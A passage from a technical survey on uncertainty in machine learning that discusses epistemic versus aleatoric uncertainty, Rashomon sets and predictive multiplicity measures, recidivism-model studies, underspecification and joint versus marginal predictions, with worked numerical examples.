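These are artificial constructions, and Young doesn't estimate how much of the uncertainty in real applications is mechanism-reducible. He also credits earlier work with the idea that an uncertainty's source and its reducibility are separate, and claims only the proofs as new. But the problem can arise easily, since it requires only some fact that affects the cases of interest and has no detectable effect on the sampled cases.

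### An observation that increases epistemic uncertainty

More information can even raise the mutual-information term. In another of Young's examples, J and the label Y are independent fair coin tosses. Knowing J doesn't help to predict Y, so the term is zero and all the uncertainty about Y is aleatoric. A sensor then reports whether J and Y differ (their XOR). The reading alone leaves Y at 50/50, but anyone who also learns J can work out Y exactly, so the term rises from zero to log 2.

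The reading leaves the learner no worse off, since the total uncertainty about Y is log 2 both before and after it. The sensor has turned noise into ignorance, much as recording the patient's group did in the clinic, because a fact about J would now settle the value of Y.

In Young's general formula for such changes, the expected reduction in the term equals the information that an observation gives about J, minus the information it would give about J to somebody who already knew Y. For the XOR sensor this is 0 − log 2, so the term is expected to increase by log 2.

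Such an increase requires an observation that bears directly on the outcome in question. Ordinary training examples concern other cases, and they add no information about the new label for someone who already knows the right model. Under that assumption, the average aleatoric uncertainty stays constant as data arrive. Total uncertainty cannot rise on average with new observations, so epistemic uncertainty cannot either.

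Young also reports an increase in the mutual-information term with data that look more ordinary. He simulated Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. Two candidate processes were identical between −3 and 3, where all the data lay, and differed further out. For a prediction at 4, the term rose from 0.0115 nats with two examples to 0.0145 with 32. The examples never favoured either process, but the two processes extrapolated from them differently.

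In this simulation, J identifies the process that produced the curve but not the curve itself. The uncertainty that remains after learning J therefore includes ignorance about the curve, which most people would call epistemic and which the extra examples do reduce. The result shows that doubt about one question can matter more to a prediction as other doubts shrink, not that ordinary data make a learner more ignorant overall.

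### "Reducible" by which data?

Young anticipates the objection that nobody means the definition so literally. Most researchers would say that epistemic uncertainty is reducible in principle, by some data, and one label from region 1 counts as some data. The literature supports this reading. Kirchhof and colleagues, for instance, illustrate reducible uncertainty with training on more data from new regions of the input space. Young agrees that the looser reading removes the contradiction, because the definition and the mutual-information measure then refer to the same uncertainty.

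Young answers that people still rely on the strict definition when they build and test systems. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source, which would waste the entire budget in the two-region example. Researchers often validate a measure of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows, and Young cites Kendall and Gal's paper as an example. In at least one widely used method, the deep evidential regression of Amini and colleagues, this shrinkage is built into the formula. Young adds that disagreement among separately trained networks, a common substitute for the mutual-information term, can vanish while the term itself stays high.

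This answer is persuasive for systems that can only draw more of the same data. It is weaker for active learning, in which the system chooses which cases people label. A system that can request a label for any case it is uncertain about will choose region 1 and resolve the question immediately. The problem remains when no such label is available, perhaps because region 1 is a future period, a hospital that shares no records or an experiment too dangerous to run.

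Checking the model's calibration would not reveal the problem in advance. A model is calibrated if events it gives a 50% probability happen half the time. Young notes that the 50/50 prediction passes this test, which is true on average over the possible values of J. But J has only one actual value, and labels from region 1 would show that the prediction is poor, but the learner does not have those labels.

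"By some data" is also vague about which data somebody could obtain. Sale and colleagues discuss systems with "unobservable" directions, meaning differences between states that no quantity of sensor readings can reveal. An odometer, for example, shows how far a car has travelled but not where it started, however long somebody records its readings. The starting point is a definite fact, so the uncertainty about it is epistemic, but it persists until somebody uses another instrument. This case and Young's both suggest that anyone who calls uncertainty reducible should name the data that would reduce it. A single figure for epistemic uncertainty doesn't show whether to collect more of the same data or a different kind.

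### Conflicting definitions

Kirchhof and colleagues reviewed the literature and found several disagreements, including the one over the word "reducible". They list seven schools of thought and show that some lead to opposite conclusions about the same simple case. In that case, a learner has narrowed the possible models down to two, one of which gives an outcome probability 0 and the other probability 1. Young's learner is in this position when the labels are noiseless.

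Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models find it maximal here, since no two predictions could differ more. Those who define it by how many models remain plausible find it close to zero, because only two are left. Others measure how far the case lies from the training data, so their answer depends on how many examples were nearby. The example is purely theoretical, and its inputs, outcomes and model class are all fixed, so the conflict comes from the definitions rather than from poor estimates or an unclear setting. Young's contradiction also depends on choosing the mutual-information term as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

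Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. Some authors define it as the risk that the best model in the chosen class would still have with infinite data. Others count only the noise that no model could remove. In the clinic, with the patient's group on record and only constant rules allowed, the first definition gives 0.24 and the second gives 0.20. The difference of 0.04 is the model-class gap, which a better rule can reduce but more records cannot. One proposed axiom requires all epistemic uncertainty to vanish as the sample grows without limit, so accepting it means counting the gap as aleatoric. But a practitioner who counts it that way may never try the better rule, which is a good reason to count it as epistemic.

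The choice affects both categories, because many methods calculate epistemic uncertainty by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total. Kirchhof and colleagues also include a school, represented by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, that uses the terms only to communicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, their ICLR Blogposts version, adds two approaches that largely set the division aside. One identifies specific causes of uncertainty, such as an ambiguous question, and the other designs a separate measure for each practical task.

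Even so, Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms. They think the terms quickly convey the intention behind a method and remain important in training, especially for choosing which examples to label. They ask authors who use the terms to define them exactly and state what the estimate is for.

The best defence of the distinction accepts that it is relative. A car's speed is also relative, but it is exact once the frame of reference is specified. For uncertainty, the frame consists of the inputs, the hypothesis space, the population and the data that the learner may collect. Within that frame, there is a definite answer to what would remain uncertain for somebody who knew the true distribution, even if nobody can compute it. Sale and colleagues argue that this answer can be essential for controlling a system. Acting on the system can reduce epistemic uncertainty, so exploration may be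 worthwhile, but it cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty.

Engineers defend the distinction on similar grounds. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* argues that the two kinds have different sources and fundamentally different meanings, as long as analysts state their assumptions clearly. Its example is the wind load on a building. The wind varies randomly, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical records, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain and improves with more data. An analyst who merged the two kinds could no longer tell which part of the uncertainty longer records would reduce.

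When it is in dispute whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric, analysts can test whether the label affects their conclusions. Risk assessors at PNNL, a US national laboratory, had a mostly deterministic model whose uncertain inputs were hard to classify. They set out to classify the inputs in different ways and check whether the study's conclusions changed. If the conclusions stay the same, the dispute makes no practical difference to that study. If they change, the choice of label is an assumption that the analysts need to justify.

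## How many models fit the data almost equally well, and how far do they disagree?

Once an analyst has fixed the inputs, the hypothesis space H and the source of the data, the remaining doubt is about which predictor in H to trust. One way to study it is to gather all the models that fit the data about as well as the best one and see where their predictions differ.

### From the version space to the near-optimal set

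In the simplest case, there is no noise and H contains the true rule. A single mistake on the training data then rules a model out, and the models that make no mistakes form the version space. Suppose a disease affects exactly those people whose blood level of some protein exceeds an unknown cutoff, and H contains every cutoff from 0 to 100. If the highest level among the healthy patients is 40 and the lowest among the ill patients is 55, the version space contains the cutoffs between 40 and 55. These models agree about a patient at 30 or 70 but disagree about a patient at 50.

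A posterior gives each model in this set a weight. Without noise, a model that fits every example has a likelihood of 1 and any other model has a likelihood of 0. Bayes' rule therefore removes the models outside the version space and rescales the prior over the rest. If all cutoffs were equally likely beforehand, the patient at 50 is ill with probability 2/3, because two thirds of the remaining cutoffs lie below 50.

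The version space is of little use when outcomes are noisy. Even the Bayes predictor then makes mistakes, so the version space may be empty, or it may contain only models that have fitted the noise. The near-optimal set avoids this problem by allowing a tolerance, ε:

{h in H : R_emp(h) ≤ R_emp(ĥ) + ε}

In the clinic example, three of the ten patients were ill, and a rule that predicts the constant a for every patient has an empirical risk of 0.21 + (a − 0.3)². With a tolerance of 0.01, the near-optimal set contains every constant from 0.2 to 0.4. The best constant for the whole population is 0.4, the upper endpoint of that range.

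Under log loss, measured in nats, a model's likelihood on n examples is e^(−n·R_emp). With a flat prior, a model whose empirical risk is ε above the minimum therefore has e^(−nε) times the posterior density of ĥ. For ε = 0.01, that ratio is 0.37 with 100 examples and about 0.00005 with 1,000. A near-optimal set with a tolerance of 0.01 includes the model in both cases, although with 1,000 examples its posterior density is negligible compared with that of ĥ.

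A near-optimal set with a fixed tolerance ε therefore measures something different from the posterior. As the data grow without limit, the set settles on the models whose risk is within ε of that of h*, while the posterior keeps narrowing. For the set to narrow at the same rate, the tolerance would have to shrink as 1/n. For a regular model with one parameter, a tolerance of about 1.9/n gives a set that covers roughly the central 95% of the posterior.

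### The Rashomon effect

Researchers often call the set of near-optimal models the Rashomon set. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) used "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models with about the same error. He took the name from a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories.

His main example is variable selection. An analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear regression that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and the usual practice is to keep the equation with the smallest sum of squared errors. Breiman points out that many other equations generally come within 1% of it. He writes out three equations to illustrate the problem:

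| Equation | Variables used |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 8, 12, 17, 27 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 15, 21, 22 |
| 3 | 2, 7, 8, 11, 28 |

Only variable 8 appears in two of the three equations, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. Someone trying to learn which variables matter would get a different answer from each equation.

These equations are illustrations, but Breiman also reports results from real fits. When he removed a random 2–3% of the data and regrew a decision tree, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

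Breiman was mostly concerned with the conflicting explanations that such models give. Models that conflict in this way may still make similar predictions, because correlated variables can stand in for one another. Even two equations with no variable in common may make nearly the same forecast for most people.

### How quickly the set shrinks

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the term Rashomon ratio for the near-optimal set's share of H. This is the number of near-optimal models divided by the total number if H is finite, or a ratio of volumes if the models have continuous parameters.

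In the clinic example, H contains the constants from 0 to 1. For a tolerance ε, the near-optimal set is an interval of width 2√ε, as long as it fits inside that range. Cutting the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0025 therefore halves the set, from 20% of H to 10%.

The same reasoning works for d parameters if the risk has a single minimum and rises quadratically from it in every direction. The set's width in each direction then shrinks as √ε, so its volume shrinks as ε^(d/2). With ten parameters, cutting ε to a quarter of its value divides the volume by 1,024.

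Neural networks do not have this shape, because some changes to their weights leave the function unchanged. A tiny example shows the consequence. Let one rule predict ax₁ + bx₂ and another predict abx₁, with a and b between 0 and 1 in both. The inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1, and the right prediction is always zero. The excess risk is a² + b² for the sum and (ab)² for the product. The near-optimal sets take up these shares of the possible weights:

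| Tolerance | Sum, ax₁ + bx₂ | Product, abx₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |

The sum requires both weights to be close to zero, while the product requires only one to be small and lets the other take any value. Cutting the tolerance to a hundredth of its value shrinks the set of acceptable weights by a factor of 100 for the sum, but only by a factor of about six for the product.

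Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies such models, shows that in general the volume at small tolerances is proportional to ε^λ times a power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ equals d/2 in regular models and is never larger, and often much smaller, in singular ones. In the product rule, λ is 1/2, although d/2 is 1.

A large volume of good weights does not imply much disagreement, because different weights can compute the same function. Every pair with ab = 0 does, as did the reordered neurons in Rügamer's networks. The share of weights that fit well also depends on how the programmer writes the parameters and what range they allow. Semenova and colleagues define an alternative measure that avoids this double counting. They list the distinct patterns of predictions that models in H can produce on the dataset and calculate what fraction of those patterns near-optimal models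 produce. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, warn that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of cases.

### Why noise can enlarge the set

Random errors in the labels can enlarge the near-optimal set because they shrink the differences between models' error rates. If each yes/no label flips with probability ρ, a model with error rate L on the correct labels has an expected error rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L on the noisy ones. If 20% of the labels flip, two models with error rates of 10% and 15% on the correct labels have expected error rates of 26% and 29% on the noisy ones, so the difference falls from five points to three. A tolerance of four points would exclude the worse model with correct labels but include it with noisy ones.

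Semenova and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that random label noise does not shrink the near-optimal set when population risk defines it. Their own explanation of why near-optimal sets are often large includes what analysts do about noise, and it has four steps:

1. Noise makes the loss more variable from case to case. For a yes/no prediction, the variance of the loss is L(1 − L), so for the better model above it rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.
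2. Because of the higher variance, a model's error on the training data becomes a less reliable guide to its error on new data.
3. Analysts notice the difference when they test their models on held-back data, and they respond by choosing a simpler hypothesis space.
4. Near-optimal models make up a larger share of that simpler space.

Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance rises under several kinds of label noise. Their evidence for the analysts' response comes from adding noise to four real datasets and fitting decision trees. The gap between training and held-out error widened, and cross-validation, which repeatedly tests on held-back parts of the data, selected shallower trees. They support the last step with results on 19 datasets and a proof for decision trees under additional assumptions.

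That last step concerns the share of models in H that are good, which can grow just because H has become smaller. Ten good models out of 100 is a larger share than a million out of a trillion. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) addresses this by treating the simple models as representatives of the larger original space. If many simple models do well, the larger space must also contain many good and varied models.

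Semenova and colleagues also compare the predictions directly, without changing H. Their measure, pattern diversity, is the average number of cases on which two distinct prediction patterns from the near-optimal set differ. They argue that it tends to increase with label noise.

Aleatoric uncertainty can therefore increase epistemic uncertainty. Noisy outcomes carry less information about which model is right, so more models remain plausible for a given amount of data. Least-squares regression showed the same effect, since its expected estimation gap is proportional to the noise variance.

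### Listing small trees and sampling large networks

For some hypothesis spaces, a program can list every near-optimal model. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) did this in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* for small decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes/no questions. With ten yes/no features and at most four levels of questions, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, too many to check one by one.

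The TreeFARMS program discards large groups of decision trees at once. It scores each tree by its error rate plus a penalty for every leaf, the end point of a series of questions. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per leaf, the best score is 0.20, and the program should keep all trees within 10% of that score, or up to 0.22. A partly built tree has four leaves, and the ones that are already final misclassify 19% of the data. Even if the rest of the tree made no mistakes, its score would be at least 0.23, so the program can drop this tree and every extension that keeps those final leaves.

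Records with the same features but different outcomes tighten the bound further, because no tree can classify all of them correctly. The program also saves memory by grouping trees and subtrees with equal scores, since there may be far more trees than possible scores.

The lists can still be very long. On COMPAS, a dataset about US defendants that researchers often use to study predictions of reoffending, about 10¹² trees scored within 15% of the best score. TreeFARMS can sample uniformly from such a set without listing every tree. Xin and colleagues report that random forests and the Bayesian method BART, two common methods for producing many trees, do not sample the near-optimal set effectively.

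Nobody can list all the near-optimal settings of a large neural network, so researchers sample them. The obvious method is to train the network repeatedly from different random starting weights. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, describes alternatives that need less computation. One switches off random parts of a trained network, a technique called dropout, and keeps the variants that still perform well enough. Another examines how the loss curves around a single trained network to find how far its weights can move without making it perform much worse.

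Both shortcuts explore only the neighbourhood of one trained network. Retraining explores more widely, but it finds only the models that the training algorithm tends to reach, so it may miss a very different network with an equally low loss. Ganesh and colleagues add that some of the trained models may fall outside the near-optimal set, which makes them useless for measuring it.

If every sampled model belongs to the set, the sample gives a lower bound on the number of cases in conflict. Any disagreement it reveals about a patient is a disagreement between good models, but good models outside the sample may disagree about patients on whom all the sampled models agree.

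### Counting the conflicts

Marx, Calmon and Ustun proposed two measures of predictive multiplicity in 2020, and Hsu and Calmon restate them formally. Both measures compare near-optimal models with a baseline model, usually ĥ. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one near-optimal model predicts differently from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases whose predictions could change if the baseline were replaced with a single other near-optimal model.

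The table gives ten invented cases and three models, which for this example are the only models in H:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ĥ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The baseline ĥ makes two mistakes and the other models make three each, so a tolerance of 0.1 admits all of them. Model h₁ differs from ĥ in cases 2, 3 and 4, and h₂ differs from it in cases 1, 5 and 6. Replacing ĥ with either model changes three predictions, so discrepancy is 30%. At least one of the two models differs from ĥ in six cases, so ambiguity is 60%. With a tolerance of 0.05, only ĥ would remain, and both measures would be zero.

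Low error limits discrepancy, because in a yes/no problem two models can disagree about a case only if one of them is wrong. Discrepancy can therefore be at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance, a total of 50% here. Ambiguity has no such limit, because each additional model can disagree with the baseline on a different case. If the competitors were eight models that each matched ĥ except on a different one of the eight cases it gets right, ambiguity would be 80%, although discrepancy would be only 10%.

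The two measures can also rank real datasets differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) compares prediction tasks from medicine, lending and criminal justice. A dataset on rearrest had the highest discrepancy, but one on sleep apnea had the highest ambiguity.

Both measures use final yes/no decisions, which can exaggerate small differences. In an example from Hsu and Calmon, one model gives a class a probability of 0.49 and another gives it 0.51. These probabilities are nearly equal, but a cutoff of 0.5 turns them into opposite decisions. Hsu and Calmon's own measure, Rashomon capacity, uses the probabilities instead.

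The capacity for one case measures how widely the predictions of all near-optimal models spread. For any weighting of the models, the spread is the weighted average Kullback–Leibler divergence of their predictions from a central distribution, chosen to make that average as small as possible. If the largest spread that any weighting gives is C bits, the capacity is 2^C. It ranges from 1, when all predictions are identical, to the number of classes, when for every class some near-optimal model assigns it probability 1.

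For a given set of weights, the spread is the mutual-information term. As a measure of epistemic uncertainty, that term takes its weights from the posterior, whereas Rashomon capacity uses the weights that make it largest. For two models in a yes/no problem, the capacities are:

| The two models' probabilities | C in bits | Rashomon capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.0003 | 1.0002 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.44 |
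| 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 |

Hsu and Calmon prove that producing the capacity for a given case never takes more models than there are classes. A clinic could therefore show a doctor the two forecasts for a patient that conflict most, without describing thousands of models.

### Two views of recidivism data

Predicting whether people will reoffend has become a standard test of these ideas. Marx, Calmon and Ustun studied linear classifiers, for which integer programming can exactly identify the near-optimal models that conflict most. On recidivism data, they found competing models whose predictions conflicted sharply. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* reports that the conflicts can also affect some groups more than others. For rearrest predictions, ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics.

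Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much less conflict when they studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They assembled records of about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 features for each person, and used later court and prison records to identify who had returned to prison for a new crime within five years. They trained models on about 10,000 releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

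Singh and Castillo's models were simple scoring systems with whole-number points. They ran an optimiser from ten random seeds to find accurate models, then searched near each result for models with similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. With a tolerance of 0.01, this gave 78 models.

The models weighted the features quite differently, but their predictions were similar. Two models drawn at random from the pool gave the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91% of the time. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the people, and most of the disagreements involved people whose scores were close to the cutoff.

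The models agree more than their similar accuracy alone would explain. Singh and Castillo derive the lowest average agreement possible for models with given error rates, which occurs when the models' mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. In the ten-case table, the three models make eight mistakes in total, and their average pairwise agreement is 60%. If those mistakes fell in eight different cases, agreement would be 47%, the lowest possible. For 78 models that are wrong about 35% of the time, roughly the test error of Singh and Castillo's initial models, the lowest possible agreement is about 54%. The observed 91% is so much higher because the models tend to be wrong about the same people.

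These results differ from the earlier findings partly because they use a different measure. Ambiguity counts a case if at least one near-optimal model contradicts the baseline, while a single disagreeing model barely changes average agreement. The pool of models that agrees 91% of the time still gives conflicting predictions for about 30% of the people, which is the figure to compare with an ambiguity score.

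The amount of disagreement found also depends on the search method. Integer programming searches the whole near-optimal set for the worst conflict, whereas Singh and Castillo's pool contains only the models their search retained, and the optimiser stopped before proving that its solutions were the best. They acknowledge that they did not test whether some near-optimal model could reverse a particular person's prediction.

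Their models also had to meet requirements that earlier studies did not impose. A worse record could never lower a person's risk score, and the models had to have similarly small differences in error rates between groups. Singh and Castillo suggest that these requirements may have removed some of the conflicting models. Their results therefore support only the conclusion that models that could plausibly have been deployed in this system agreed about most cases. They do not show that models in the full near-optimal set agree as often, or that the result holds in other jurisdictions.

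### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

All these measures count conflicts on a particular set of cases, and models that agree there can disagree elsewhere. Suppose two blood markers always rise and fall together at the hospital that supplied the data. One model that relies on the first marker and another that relies on the second give identical predictions for all its patients, so ambiguity there is zero. At another hospital, a common drug affects only one marker, and the models disagree. More records from the original hospital would not reveal the conflict, just as more labels from region 0 did not reveal the hidden bit in Young's example.

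D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that this happens often. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. Nothing in the procedure favors the model that will work in new conditions, so incidental choices, such as the random seed, determine which one it returns.

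They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which a model learns the wrong rule because that rule predicts well on the training data. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink carried information that the rest of the image might lack, so even the best predictor for those images would have used it. Every well-trained model should share such a defect, whereas with underspecification only some of the equally good models have it.

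D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network several times, changing only choices such as the random seed, and confirmed that the held-out scores matched. They then ran "stress tests" of behaviour that the held-out scores did not measure. Some tests compared performance across subgroups. Others used data from a changed source, such as images with added noise, or altered a single input and checked whether the output changed when it should not. If all the models deteriorate equally, the new conditions may just be harder, but if they deteriorate by different amounts, the original data did not determine the behaviour being tested.

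D'Amour and colleagues applied this test to image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from electronic health records, and found signs of underspecification in all four. They also suggest that requiring the right behaviour in new conditions need not reduce held-out performance. If several models tie on the original data, choosing the one that also passes a stress test may not lower performance on that data.

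Given these findings, Singh and Castillo's 91% agreement is weak evidence of how the 78 models would behave elsewhere, because the test data came from a later year but from the same prisons. The models weight the features differently, so their predictions could diverge in a population where those features are related differently.

### Multiplicity and uncertainty

Predictive multiplicity overlaps with epistemic uncertainty but concerns only the models that somebody might reasonably select, while epistemic uncertainty takes account of every model the posterior allows. Ganesh and colleagues compare the two by starting from the posterior predictive, which averages over all the models in H. To describe multiplicity, they discard every model outside the near-optimal set, rescale the remaining posterior weights and average again.

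Ganesh and colleagues use the entropy of the new average as one measure of multiplicity. This entropy cannot separate disagreement from noise, as with the two people who predicted a coin toss. They also give a version based on the variance of the models' predictions, which is zero whenever the models agree.

Even measures that isolate disagreement can give different answers, because a near-optimal model may have very little posterior weight. Suppose one model gives a patient a 10% chance of disease and has 99% of the posterior, while another gives 90% and has the remaining 1%. The mutual-information term is only 0.025 bits, so epistemic uncertainty is low by the usual measure. But if both models are within the tolerance, the exponent in Rashomon capacity is 0.53 bits, just as it would be with equal posterior weights.

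If the prior and H are sound, the smaller figure is the better guide to what to believe about the patient. The larger figure measures how much the patient's prediction could depend on which model a developer chooses among those that meet the same standard. Ganesh and colleagues therefore recommend using uncertainty measures to decide which new data would be most informative, and multiplicity to study how development choices affect the result. Those choices can include how to clean the data or which type of model to use, so the set of acceptable models may extend beyond one hypothesis space.

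Multiplicity is how much predictions differ between models that are acceptable for the same sample. This is also distinct from the variance in the division of error into bias, variance and noise, which is how much one procedure's predictions would change if it were trained on a different sample.

### How the tolerance drives the figures

Measuring multiplicity requires a tolerance but no prior over models, and papers define the tolerance differently. Semenova and colleagues add the tolerance, ε, to the lowest empirical risk. Xin and colleagues multiply the best score by 1 + ε, and Hsu and Calmon use ε as the highest risk they allow. If the best model has a risk of 0.30 and ε is 0.05, the three definitions allow risks up to 0.35, 0.315 and 0.05. The last limit would exclude every model, so a value of ε means little without its definition.

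Raising the tolerance can only add models, so ambiguity, discrepancy and Rashomon capacity can rise but never fall. Average agreement can rise or fall, depending on how closely the added models resemble the earlier ones. When Singh and Castillo raised the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.05, the guaranteed minimum agreement fell, because less accurate models can differ more in their mistakes, but the observed agreement stayed high.

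Ambiguity and discrepancy also depend on which performance measure defines the near-optimal set. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* compares sets defined by training loss, by how well the model ranks cases, and by calibration, and found that both quantities varied considerably between them. Two models can rank patients equally well even though one gives everybody much higher probabilities than the other, so a set defined by ranking alone may include models that a set defined by loss would exclude.

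Hsu and Calmon describe competing models as statistically indistinguishable, which suggests basing the tolerance on how precisely the data can measure performance. On a test set of 1,881 people, an error rate of 35% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is close to a tolerance of one point. Comparing two models on the same people is more precise, because the cases on which they agree cancel out. If they disagree about 9% of the people, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points. With 100 times as many people, it would be 0.07 points, and a tolerance of one point would then include models that the data clearly show to be worse.

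A developer might still accept those models because they are cheaper or easier to explain. The tolerance then reflects how much accuracy the developer is willing to give up, so the resulting ambiguity no longer measures only what cannot be determined from the data.

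## What is lost when training returns one model?

Whatever tolerance a developer accepts, the usual practice is to deploy a single model from the near-optimal set. An argument in four steps explains what this practice loses:

1. The training data leave many models nearly tied.
2. The tied models disagree about some inputs.
3. Training returns one model, which contains only its own answers.
4. Nobody can therefore read the disagreement off that model.

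Breiman's regressions, the recidivism studies and D'Amour's stress tests support the first two steps, although the amount of disagreement varies a lot between problems. The third step describes how ordinary training works. A fitted network is a list of weights, and the same list could result whether the data ruled out every alternative or left thousands possible.

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* states that if a learner commits to a single hypothesis, all the uncertainty in its predictions counts as aleatoric, and its epistemic uncertainty is zero. This zero results from keeping one hypothesis and is no evidence that the hypothesis is right. Analysts sometimes keep the model with the highest posterior probability because averaging over the whole posterior takes a lot of computation, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that this model doesn't capture epistemic uncertainty either.

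### Two coins with the same fit

Suppose one coin lands heads 5 times in 10 tosses and another lands heads 500 times in 1,000. The hypothesis space contains every heads probability from 0 to 1, and the best fit for both coins is 0.5. A plug-in prediction treats that value as certainly true, while the posterior predictive averages over all the heads probabilities. With a uniform prior, the two coins compare as follows:

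| | 5 heads in 10 | 500 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted heads probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the posterior | 0.139 | 0.016 |
| Next toss is heads, plug-in | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Next toss is heads, posterior predictive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Next ten tosses are all heads, plug-in | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| Next ten tosses are all heads, posterior predictive | 0.0085 | 0.0010 |

The fitted value is 0.5 for both coins, so it doesn't show the difference between them. The averaged prediction for one toss is also the same for both, as in Senge and colleagues' coin example. The difference appears in the averaged prediction for several tosses together.

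After h heads in n tosses, a uniform prior gives the next toss a heads probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). For the first coin this is 6/12. If that toss lands heads, the probability rises to 7/13 for the next one, then to 8/14, and so on up to 15/21 for the tenth. The product of these ten fractions is 0.0085. The plug-in calculation uses 1/2 for all ten tosses, because someone certain of the heads probability would not revise it after a run of heads. For the second coin, each new head raises the probability by only about 0.0005, so the two calculations nearly agree.

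Suppose a ticket pays $300 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The plug-in calculation gives it a value of 29 cents for either coin. The posterior predictive gives it a value of $2.55 for the first coin and 31 cents for the second.

The difference between the coins also matters for less extreme predictions. For both coins, the plug-in calculation gives the number of heads in the next 100 tosses a standard deviation of 5, so anything from 40 to 60 would be unsurprising. The posterior predictive gives a standard deviation of 5.2 for the second coin but 14.7 for the first, which widens the first coin's range to about 21 to 79.

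The figures for the first coin depend heavily on the prior. Most people would be fairly sure beforehand that an ordinary coin is close to fair. If their prior carries as much weight as 200 earlier tosses, half of them heads, the chance of ten further heads is only 0.0012. The uniform prior is better suited to an unfamiliar process, such as a new drug that has helped five of its first ten patients.

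### Predicting several outcomes together

A prediction for one outcome is a marginal prediction, and a prediction for a combination of outcomes is a joint prediction. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, argue that many decisions depend on joint predictions. They imagine a service that recommends two films to a customer and wants the customer to enjoy at least one. The customer is equally likely to be of either of two types, with these chances of enjoying each film:

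| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Second type | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

A service that ranks films by their average chance of being liked recommends films 3 and 4. A customer of any type then has a 0.27 × 0.5, or about 14%, chance of liking neither. Films 1 and 2 have lower averages, but the customer is almost certain to like one of them. The averages don't show this because they leave out that whoever dislikes film 1 likes film 2.

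Joint predictions also show when it is worth gathering information. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares a coin known to be fair with one that has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The marginal prediction for a single toss is 50/50 for both. Suppose a player may choose a coin before each of ten tosses and wants as many heads as possible. Always tossing the fair coin yields five heads on average. Tossing the unknown coin first yields 7.25 on average, because the player can keep using it if it lands heads, for a total of ten, or switch to the fair coin if it lands tails, for an average of 4.5.

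Wen and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward lost by using an approximate joint prediction, for any decision whose reward depends on a given group of outcomes. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the prediction differs from the exact posterior predictive by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of d nats, the decision that looks best under the prediction earns, on average, at most √(2d) less than the best achievable. A divergence of 0.02, for example, limits the loss to 0.2. The bound is loose, and uninformative once d reaches 0.5, but it requires accuracy only for the outcomes that the decision depends on.

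To measure how much ordinary networks lose, Osband and colleagues generated yes/no problems with two inputs, using small random networks to produce the labels. They scored each method by the divergence between its predictions and the true probabilities. On one label at a time, a single trained network scored 0.129. The best method, which draws many networks from an approximate posterior, scored 0.122, only 5% better. On ten labels predicted jointly, the single network scored 1.367 and the sampling method 0.947, 31% better. A plain deep ensemble scored 1.356, so training several networks does not by itself fix joint predictions.

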